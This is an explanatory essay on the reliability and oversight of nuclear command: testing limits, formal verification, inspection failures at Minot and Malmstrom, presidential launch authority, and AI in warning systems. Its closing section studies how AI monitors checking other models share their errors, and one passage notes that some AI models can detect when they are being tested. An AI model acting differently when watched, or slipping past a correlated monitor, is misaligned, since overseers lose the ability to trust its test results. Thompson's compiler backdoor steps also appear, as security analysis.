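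Nobody can run millions of trials of how a room of officers responds to a false alarm. American officers caught four serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, but four successes show, at 99 per cent confidence, only that the chance of missing such an alarm was no more than about 68 per cent.

Trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so engineers can't predict its reliability in one environment by testing it in another.

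### Broken without anyone knowing

A defect in a part that is rarely used can stay hidden for years, like a flat spare tyre in a car. Engineers call this a dormant fault. The W47 warhead had one: a wire inside it grew brittle, which would have mattered only when the arming mechanism pulled the wire out.

Regular tests limit how long a dormant fault can last. Suppose a backup part breaks at random, on average once in ten years, and that every test finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair:

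| How often someone tests the part | Share of the time it is broken |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 4.8% |
| Once a month | 0.4% |
| Once a day | 0.01% |

If nobody ever tested the part, it would have a 63 per cent chance of being broken after ten years. Self-tests are useful because equipment can run them every day, or every second, using almost no resources.

A self-test finds only the faults it is designed to detect. In June 1980, NORAD's line-check messages tested whether the lines were open but did not check that the messages' contents were correct.

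Engineers cannot fully test some parts. A weaklink protects a warhead by failing in a fire, so engineers have to destroy one to see it work and then assume that the others are like it. The Air Force runs simulated launches of Minuteman missiles, in which crews turn their keys but the process stops just before the missile would fire. It tests the missile itself in flight. No test covers the whole chain from a warning to a nuclear explosion, so planners have to combine results from tests of separate parts.

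### Does Strategic Command know how reliable its system is?

In March 2026, Peter Hayes, the director of the Nautilus Institute, published an analysis of how Strategic Command combines such results. He based it on a 2020 instruction that the institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

The instruction defines weapon reliability as the chance that a warhead detonates at its target, excluding enemy action. Planners multiply this by the chances that the weapon survives until launch, gets through enemy defences and does not hit the ground on the way. They do not include crew reliability, which the armed services measure separately to find weaknesses and trends.

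Hayes illustrates the gap with invented figures. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and carries out an order 85 per cent of the time, the combined chance is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. Each service chooses its own method for the crew figure, which makes the results hard to compare. Strategic Command also grades some radio links, counting 99 per cent connectivity as satisfactory and less than 96 per cent as unacceptable. The instruction does not explain how a poor grade should change the crew figure.

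Hayes argues that these precise numbers may give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. He shows that the calculation is incomplete, but he has no direct evidence that it has misled anyone. The government has withheld many of the figures and test requirements, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the estimates are.

His stronger argument is that peacetime tests are a poor guide to war. He draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who argued that nobody could give a meaningful single figure for the chance of getting a message through during a nuclear attack. That chance would change from minute to minute as aircraft flew out of radio range, generators ran out of fuel and explosions disturbed the atmosphere. Operators would also have to improvise, and exercises can't fully test how well they would do so because the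 security procedures exist to discourage improvisation.

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, and that he could not really explain why the system worked so well. By the zero-failure formula, his record shows with 99 per cent confidence only that the peacetime rate was no more than about two losses a year.

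All these measurements concern the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes that the order to launch was valid. A simulated launch shows that a crew can carry out such an order, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone would stop a mistaken one.

### What a proof covers

A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years, but a mathematical proof can cover them all at once.

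Formal verification starts with a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. A coded lock's specification might require it to open whenever someone enters the stored code and at no other time. The next step is to prove that the program meets the specification for every input. A separate program called a proof checker then rejects any step of the proof that does not follow from the rules of logic.

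The checker only has to follow the proof, not find it, so it can be small, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a 17.4-million-line proof that six checkers accepted and no human had read.

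Proof checkers shorten the chain of monitors. People can rely on a small checker instead of a much larger program, and anyone who distrusts the checker can write another. This still leaves the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must be correct for its safety claims to hold and that nothing else in the system checks.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its users must still trust:

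- about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code, in the version for ARM processors
- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel
- the processor and memory, including their protection against tampering
- any device that can write to memory without going through the processor
- the proof checker and the rules of logic

The project considers the last item much less likely to cause trouble than the others. Without the proofs, a reviewer would have to examine many thousands of lines of code. But the kernel is only one part of a computer system. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that installing seL4 does not give people a verified system. The proofs apply to particular configurations, and critical programs that run on the kernel need proofs of their own.

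A program that has been proved correct can still fail because of a bug in its trusted computing base, the software that the proof assumes works. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that Claude then ran 105 million automated tests on the program. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs in order to run. It also found a crash in the code that reads archive files, a part of the program that nobody had specified or proved correct.

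### Thompson's compiler

The bug in that supporting software was an accident. The computer scientist Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how somebody could sabotage a trusted program on purpose. His target was the compiler, which translates the source code that people write into instructions for the machine. The attack takes three steps:

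1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the computer's login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker changes it again so that, whenever it translates a new version of the compiler, it adds both changes.
3. The attacker translates this compiler once, then deletes the changes from its source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of either program will now find nothing wrong. But the working compiler still adds the secret password to each login program it compiles, and it adds both changes to each new compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people from an untrusted program that processes it. He added that the same kind of trap would be even harder to find in hardware.

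A proof about seL4's source code alone would miss such a trap. For some processors, however, the project also uses automatic tools to prove that the machine instructions match the source code. This proof would fail if the compiler added something, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes another way to avoid trusting the compiler, which is to prove properties of the machine instructions directly.

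Both methods still require trusting the processor and the computer that runs the checker. Running different checkers on different makes of computer would force a saboteur to corrupt all of them in compatible ways. Like other redundancy, this helps only if the systems don't share a weakness.

### 123 libraries

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

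Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. A person would need almost six years to read them at one line a second without a break, so people have to rely on the checker.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system.

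Ruling out such failures is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over computers. But a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. For example, the software in a coded lock could meet the same guarantee and still open the lock for every code.

The specification therefore matters as much as the proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had an AI model make ten attempts at each of 164 short programming tasks. A verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted ones tied the proof to a separately defined requirement. They caution that a proof can be meaningful without such a tie. However, about 95 per cent of the accepted programs stated no requirement for the result.

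Even a stated requirement can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns zero would meet that specification. In their system, which ties every proof to a specification, between 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

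A nuclear specification needs both halves of the always/never requirement for the same reason. A lock that never opened would satisfy a rule against opening without the right code.

Three Cold War false alarms show how far a proof could have helped:

- In November 1979, a simulated attack passed from test software to live screens. The seL4 proofs cover the separation of programs, so a verified kernel might have prevented this if engineers had specified the barrier.
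- In June 1980, a chip failed, which would have broken the proof's assumption that the hardware worked.
- In September 1983, sunlight on clouds looked like missiles to a Soviet satellite. Software that met its specification perfectly could still have reported an attack.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of none that qualified yet. A coded lock might qualify now, but a missile-warning system would not, because nobody can list everything its sensors might see.

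### Putting the evidence together

Engineers combine tests, proofs and other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that such claims must be explicit, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

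Writing the argument down gives independent reviewers something to attack. They can look for dangers that the authors left out, evidence that does not support its claim, and a single cause that would defeat several safeguards. Part of an invented case for a coded lock might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| The lock opens only for the right code | A machine-checked proof | What does the specification require if the power fails halfway through the code? |
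| The hardware works as the proof assumes | 5,000 locks tested without a failure | Did the sample include old locks and cold weather? |
| Someone will notice if the lock breaks | A daily self-test | Does the test rely on the same circuit as the lock? |
| No one person can obtain the whole code | Two officers each hold half | Who prints the two halves? |

Doubt about a safety argument can matter more than the failure rate it claims. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is not certain that her claim about reliability is true. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that a check fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the other 1 per cent of cases she is wrong, and at worst the check never works. The overall chance of failure could then be as high as 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00001), or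 about 1 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the chance that she is wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a claim that a weapon meets the one-in-a-billion limit on accidental detonation, because that claim can be no more certain than the argument behind it.

A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. An independent reviewer who started by looking for ways the aircraft could catch fire would have had a better chance of finding them.

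### Why a learned model is harder to check

An engineer can state in one sentence when a coded lock should open, but nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels in an infrared image show a missile in all cloud conditions and at every angle of the sun. Engineers may instead train a model by giving it many images that people have labelled and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. These examples replace a specification, but they do not define the right answer for an image unlike any of them.

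Butler and Finelli wrote that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Without a specification, engineers can't prove that the model is correct, but they can prove narrower properties, such as that its answer for a particular image stays the same if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. Such a proof would offer little protection against an unusual reflection like the one in 1983, which could change an image much more.

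Testing is also harder for a learned model than for a lock. Engineers must evaluate the model with test launches and simulations instead of real attacks, and an enemy may try to produce images unlike either. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. Retraining can change a model's answers to many images at once, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Hayes adds that Strategic Command's 2020 instruction has no measures for an AI system's false alarms or resistance to deception.

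Engineers can specify the system around the model more easily than the model itself. A small, verified program could ensure that officers always receive the original sensor data along with the model's answer, and that the answer alone can't put bombers on alert.

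## Who checks the crews, the inspectors and the president?

A mathematical proof can show that a lock opens only for the right code, but not that the officers who hold the code will stay honest. The United States checks its people by screening the crews, inspecting their units and sending a separate agency to watch the inspectors. Outside bodies occasionally review the whole system. None of them has to approve a president's order to launch.

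### From the crew to Congress

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets the current rules. The armed services must continuously evaluate the reliability of everyone who works with nuclear weapons. People who have learned the secret ways to defeat a weapon's safeguards may not join a two-person team that could reach a weapon. The rules define "prevent" as making an event less likely, not impossible.

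| Who checks | What they can see | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and medical staff | The conduct and health of individuals | The unit |
| Inspectors from the armed services | How a unit stores, handles and guards weapons during a visit | The command above the unit; a senior Pentagon official must hear of a failure within 24 hours |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency outside the services | The service inspectors at work | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
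| Inspectors general | Programmes and tests across a whole department | The department's head and Congress |
| Congressional auditors | Plans, budgets and management across departments | Congressional committees |
| Independent commissions | Whatever their mandate and security clearances allow | Whoever appointed them |

The people in the first rows of the table see the most detail, while those in the last rows are more independent but check less often. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent *Nuclear Enterprise* (2022) directly to congressional committees, but such auditors do not watch crews load bombers.

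Warheads go through a similar process. The U.S. Code requires the heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command to assess every type of weapon each year. It also requires experts from the other two laboratories to challenge each laboratory's assessment. They deliver their criticism to that laboratory's head.

### Six missiles leave Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles, six under each wing. Six of the missiles carried nuclear warheads, though the crew believed that none did.

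The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different rack of six missiles because some of its parts were closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily worksheets, which still listed the original rack. Nobody had prepared that rack for the flight, so its missiles still had their warheads.

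Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. The first check should have come before any other work and taken about 45 minutes, but the convoy crew was already hooking up the trailer. An officer on the flight crew checked only one of the two racks, which held the inert missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The weapons sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, until a convoy crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

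The four checks were not independent, because all the groups believed they were moving inert missiles and each could assume that an earlier group had inspected them.

Crews had also weakened the safeguards over several years. They used to mark inert missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones around the rack, but by 2007 crews at Minot used a single sheet of paper. Crews also used to sign for each weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands. The Air Force kept this practice for the warheads of land-based missiles but dropped it for bombers, whose weapons normally moved only around the base. Some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

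Inspectors regularly examined every step that went wrong at Minot, but the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) found no inspection that had questioned the missing signatures. The Air Force gave its inspectors no formal training and set no formal qualifications for the job. Its written instructions had also become vague enough for inspectors and crews to argue about their meaning.

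The Senate Armed Services Committee heard from the Air Force's own investigators and from Larry Welch, the retired general who led the board's inquiry. Welch said the scope of the inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Some readiness inspections required a wing to prepare only one aircraft.

Advisory groups had also been warning more senior officials since 1995 that the military was paying less attention to its nuclear work, but the groups could only recommend changes. Generals had once held the main daily responsibility for nuclear weapons on the Air Force and Joint Staffs, but by 2007 the most senior officers with that job were colonels. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent between 5 and 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission.

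### Inspecting the inspectors

Between September 2007 and April 2008, the Air Force inspected nuclear units 21 times and passed them 20 times. Observers from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency took part in these inspections and judged five of the units unsatisfactory. If they were right about all five, the Air Force's inspectors passed at least four units that should have failed, just when they had the most reason to be strict.

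The Defense Science Board gave good reasons to believe the observers. It called 20 passes out of 21 "somewhat incredible", and it had found confusion and questionable practices in bomber units weeks after the Minot flight. But the observers' verdicts did not change any grades, because the service's report determined the rating even if the two teams later settled their differences. Senior defence leaders did not review the observers' reports.

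The agency also inspected too few wings to detect a trend. It inspected each unit once every five years, and the Air Force had only three bomber wings and three missile wings, which meant about one wing inspection a year.

The board recommended that the agency stop inspecting units in parallel and assess the inspection team instead. A second opinion on a unit does little to improve the inspectors, but a report on the inspectors can show their superiors what to correct. The agency could still inspect particular areas itself if the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked. The 2024 rules give it both roles and make it responsible for training inspectors. The inspectors and the people who assess them could therefore both miss an error in the training.

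A commander may look bad when a unit fails an inspection, so it matters who sets the grade. The board wanted inspectors to work under the authority of the command that owned the unit, because the unit would then take their findings seriously. The Air Force later added specialists from a central agency, but the command's own inspector still decided the grade and reported to its commander, according to Scott Air Force Base. The Navy's arrangement for submarine crews was simpler. Its inspectors and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency divided the work and produced one report, and the board saw no reason to change this.

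The Air Force became stricter after Minot. The Minot bomb wing lost its nuclear certification and did not regain it until March 2008. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in an inspection that May, which the agency's staff also attended, the wing received unsatisfactory grades for security during mock attacks.

But by 2011, units faced so many inspections that they lacked the time and resources to fix the faults inspectors found. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, describes a follow-up study that found 80 or 90 inspectors might examine a unit in Europe with fewer than 150 people. The study recommended extra inspections only where earlier ones had found a serious problem.

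It also criticised the screening of personnel. The Air Force automatically suspended people from nuclear duty if its doctors referred them to an off-base clinic, whatever the reason. Such a rule gives people a motive to hide illnesses that the screening depends on them to report.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It suspended more than 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Investigators had found the answers on officers' phones while looking into illegal drug use.

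The pass mark was 90 per cent, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said commanders had used the scores to decide whom to promote. Officers who could already pass therefore had a reason to cheat. The 2011 study had similarly warned that satisfying an inspection team could compete with being ready for the mission.

Malmstrom had tests, supervision and reliability screening, but these relied heavily on test scores and on officers' willingness to report one another, and the cheating undermined both. The scores could still have raised suspicion. If an honest officer has a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of a perfect score on a 30-question test is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. If almost everyone in a squadron gets a perfect score every month, the test is too easy or somebody is sharing the answers.

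A drug investigation uncovered this, but inspectors could have caught it during a unit inspection by giving officers new questions without warning.

### Equipment that belongs to two departments

Inspecting crews cannot reveal some faults. The Aircraft Monitor and Control system in a bomber or fighter, for example, monitors a nuclear weapon in flight and sends the signals that arm it or make it safe. A crew could follow every instruction and still be using equipment that nobody had tested properly.

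The Defense Department is responsible for the aircraft and the Energy Department for the weapon, so they jointly test whether the two are compatible, under a 2001 agreement that divides the work. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Aircraft Monitor and Control System’s Nuclear Certification* (2021) examined whether the tests had met both departments' requirements. The Energy Department's inspector general reported separately, in December 2020, on that department's oversight of the testing.

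This kind of problem needs a coordinated review because each department may assume that the other has run a test. Unit inspectors would not normally notice a missing test, since they take an aircraft's certification as given. Neither inspector general alone could follow the whole chain of tests, which ran through Air Force offices and Energy Department laboratories.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent review of the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. It is meant to find problems that none of the ordinary checks covers.

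Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned the first one in the early 1990s, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes how her committee examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out a proper order in time. These are the two halves of the always/never requirement. To keep some independence, the committee took briefings from experts outside government, had teams challenge its conclusions and recorded dissenting views.

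The clearest result concerned submarines, whose missiles lacked the coded locks used on many other weapons. The committee recommended adding coded control devices, and the Navy had apparently done so by 1996 or 1997.

The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Such a device would let a president who learned that an alarm was false stop missiles already in flight, but an enemy who obtained the codes could stop a justified attack. Most of the committee's findings remain classified, and it is unclear whether the military acted on this part of its work.

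Nobody did a similar review for the next three decades. Congress then required one in the defence law for fiscal year 2022, and the Biden administration promised that it would cover nuclear weapons, command systems and attack warning. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* called for a wide range of outside expertise, direction from the president and oversight by Congress. Little about the results appears to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the review found anything as important as the missing locks.

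In 2017, the military also classified the pass-fail grades units receive in nuclear inspections. The Air Force said this would keep adversaries from learning about possible weaknesses. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists replied in *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* that the services had published such results for decades without any reported harm, and that the change would help them hide embarrassing failures.

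The Air Force has a good case for hiding a gap in a particular base's defences until somebody closes it, but a much weaker one for hiding how many units fail each year. An attacker would learn little from an annual total published after a delay and without naming bases. The public could have seen from such a total that inspectors had passed 20 units out of 21.

Reviewers with full access to secrets can still lack independence if their mandate favours a particular conclusion. An investigator who must reassure the public, for example, has a reason to play down bad news. After the Minot incident, Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked a task force led by James Schlesinger to examine controls over nuclear weapons and to bolster the credibility of the American deterrent. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised the resulting report as advocacy for the nuclear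 mission.

In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published on 17 September 2026, Isabelle Williams urges every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that cover artificial intelligence. She argues that a promise to keep a human in the loop is not enough, because AI can also influence decisions through intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. The false report about the Chinese ship supports her point, because a review limited to the launch system would not have covered the chatbot that produced it.

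Williams also doubts that reviewers can still assume systems behave as their designers intended, or that tests can adequately validate them. AI developers can replace a model within months, so a review every 30 years, which might suit a mechanical switch, would be too infrequent. Reviewers would have to return whenever a model or its use changed significantly.

### Why the two-person rule stops at the president

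President Truman had little part in drafting the order to bomb Hiroshima, which the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved. Afterwards he took control of further use of atomic weapons. In 1948, a National Security Council policy gave the president the decision to use them, and later administrations left it with him. Kennedy saw no logical reason for this arrangement. "History had given him this power," he said of the president in 1962, in a conversation quoted by Knight-Boyle.

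The two-person rule guards against unauthorized acts. It works below the president because two officers can check their orders against a higher authority. They cannot check the president's own order this way because no one ranks above him, and the codes show only that the order came from him. Feaver told PBS News Hour in 2017 that there is no two-man rule "at the very top", but that the president cannot carry out his decision alone.

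The people who carry out the president's orders must obey lawful ones and refuse unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years in prison in peacetime and death in wartime. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. Lawyers review strike plans in advance and would quickly review any new plan that officers drew up during a crisis.

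Launch crews cannot apply these tests because they do not know why the president gave the order. Any refusal would have to come from the command centre that received the order or from the head of Strategic Command. Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to order an attack, he would ask what was happening and bring in other advisers. He thought it implausible that officers would simply comply with an illegal order, but he did not call it impossible.

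The law offers less protection during a war. Greg Weaver, a former senior Pentagon planner, gave the example of a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. Such a strike could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would have that effect. The officers who had to accept or reject this reasoning would have legal advice but would not be lawyers.

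Some senior officials have tried to add their own check on the president. In 1974, Schlesinger, then defense secretary, worried about President Nixon's behaviour and told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. But the officers did not have to follow either instruction over an order from the president, and neither Schlesinger nor Milley had clear power to stop a launch.

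None of this helps much against a false alarm. An officer may refuse to attack a country that has done nothing, but if the warning system shows incoming missiles, an order to retaliate will look lawful.

### Would a second consent help?

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to limit the president's authority. Knight-Boyle examines these:

| Proposal | What it would require | When it would apply |
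|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu's bill, 2025 | Approval by Congress | Before a nuclear first strike |
| Peters's bill, 2025 | Certification by the defense secretary that the order is valid and legal | Before a nuclear first strike |
| Betts and Waxman's plan | Certification by the defense secretary that the order is valid, and by the attorney general that it is legal | Except under enemy attack |
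| General two-person control | Agreement by a second senior official | Before any launch |

Opponents object that a second consent would take too long. The delay is a serious problem if missiles are already on their way, but much less so if the president wants to strike first. Kehler said there would be time in that case to question the president and call a conference. The first three proposals avoid most of the problem by not restricting retaliation.

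The second official might also be dead or out of reach. The law could let any one of several people give consent. But an attack on Washington could kill all of them at once, so at least one would have to stay outside Washington.

A more basic objection is that requiring a second leader's consent could weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope that the two leaders would disagree, and an ally that relies on American nuclear protection might fear the same. Exempting retaliation from the requirement removes most of this danger for an attack on the United States itself. The danger remains for an ally that expects the United States to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional war is going badly. Anyone who wants to limit first use has to accept weaker deterrence for such allies or argue that the threat of first use was never believable.

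Critics also say that giving an unelected official a veto would violate the constitution and weaken civilian control of the military. Feaver doubted that requiring a second person's consent would be constitutional, though he thought a requirement that the president consult more people was worth considering. But under the present system, the last protection against an unlawful order is a general who refuses it. Betts and Waxman argue that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent. A civilian attorney general with a legal duty to review the order seems easier to reconcile with civilian control than a general who must decide alone whether to defy the president.

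The second official might not be very independent, however, because presidents choose their defense secretaries and attorneys general and can dismiss them. A president could keep replacing officials until one agreed. This would take time and alert other people, so the rule would still obstruct a sudden, angry order. The rule would do much less to stop a president who had planned a strike and chosen loyal officials beforehand.

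The exemption for enemy attack creates another weakness, because somebody must decide whether an attack is under way. If a false alarm were mistaken for a real attack, the president could launch without the second consent.

William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the nuclear policy expert Tom Collina, among others, would instead reduce the danger of false alarms by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option of launching on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were designed to run continuously and often fail when crews restart them. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that the first to finish might be tempted to strike. These are practical reasons for caution, but requiring a second consent would not give a president more time to discover that an alarm was false.

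Codes have spread more easily than limits on leaders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, suggests this is because codes protect a commander's control over the weapons, while requiring a second person's consent restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to the requirement.

### Who decides in other countries?

Much less is known about how other states control their leaders. Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly each have a briefcase that connects them to the nuclear forces. Outsiders do not know whether more than one of them must approve a launch, or whether the other two only help to pass on the president's order. Perimeter could pass the launch decision to duty officers if the leadership were dead.

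In Britain, only the prime minister can authorize a launch, and France also gives the decision to its president alone. British submarine crews can fire without a code from shore, so Britain relies mainly on the procedures and people on board to prevent unauthorized use.

India and Pakistan assign command of their nuclear weapons to committees led by their prime ministers. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system.

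A committee can restrain a reckless leader only if its members are free to refuse. Neither India nor Pakistan has used a nuclear weapon in war, so nobody knows whether their committees would overrule a prime minister who wanted to use one.

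## What changes when the checks are themselves AI?

A second official who had to approve a launch would rely on much the same warning data as the president, and AI increasingly helps produce that data. Some of this AI is older software that recognises a missile launch by fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. According to Mishra and Reiner, nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems because people can predict and verify how they reach a result. Learned models are better at recognising complicated patterns but harder to check.

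### Where the United States uses AI in nuclear command

Official language has changed quickly. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) also quotes him repeating the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. The defence law for fiscal year 2025 calls for human control and states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the validation of messages from commanders.

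Such statements give few details, so part of the picture rests on outside accounts and inference:

| Job | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | In use | Official: NORAD's reports on Pathfinder |
| Maintenance | In use | Analysts' account: Mishra and Reiner describe programs that predict equipment failures from past data |
| Intelligence analysis | In use in the wider military, with an unclear role in nuclear assessments | Press reports about the Chinese ship, and inference |
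| Message routing | Unknown | Inference: it is not among the support roles that Mishra and Reiner list, but their list is not complete |
| Decision support | Planned | Official: Cotton's statement |
| Launch decision | Ruled out | Official: Cotton's statement |

The promise covers actions "critical" to informing the president, and somebody has to decide which actions qualify. If an AI model used for maintenance wrongly passed a faulty radar, the mistake could affect a warning months later, though nobody would have counted the maintenance check as part of a launch decision.

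Russia's automatic mode, as Khalin described it, would not need modern AI, because a machine can follow a list of programmed conditions without it.

### Fewer missed signals, and new mistakes

NORAD used to keep data from different sensors in separate systems, so its operators could not see it all together. Software that combines the data can reveal a threat that no single sensor shows clearly, and it works faster than people can.

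Better software could also reduce false alarms. In the earlier calculation, a satellite gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and an alarm on an ordinary day had about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a learned model cut the false alarms to one day in 10,000 without missing more attacks, that chance would rise to about 9 per cent. Officers would then have more reason to take each alarm seriously.

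Hays supports using AI to modernise nuclear command but warns of automation risks, unstable escalation and more complicated oversight. Digital equipment also gives attackers new ways to break in. If each side expects software to speed up the other's decisions, both may feel they have less time to wait for better evidence.

The benefits therefore depend on somebody catching the model's mistakes. Automation bias makes people unreliable at this, and no officer could read the raw output of 300 sensors. An obvious answer is to have a second model check the first.

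### Why two models make the same mistake

An AI monitor can check every message at any hour without getting bored or tired. But someone must still check the monitor, and a copy of the same model would share all its faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model from a different company may be less independent than it seems, because companies train on overlapping public data, build some models from the same earlier ones, and test them against the same benchmarks. If nearly all the training images of missile launches show clear skies, for example, models from several companies may misread the same unusual cloud.

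Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the problem on two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
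|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

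The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely. Some are more likely than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably give the same wrong answer more often than the figures suggest. But a monitor that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will miss the error, whatever the cause.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever it disagrees with the model it is checking would have exposed about 40 per cent of the cases on the Helm benchmark in which both were wrong, compared with 67 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. If a warning centre asks only whether a missile has been launched, there is just one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

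Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right:

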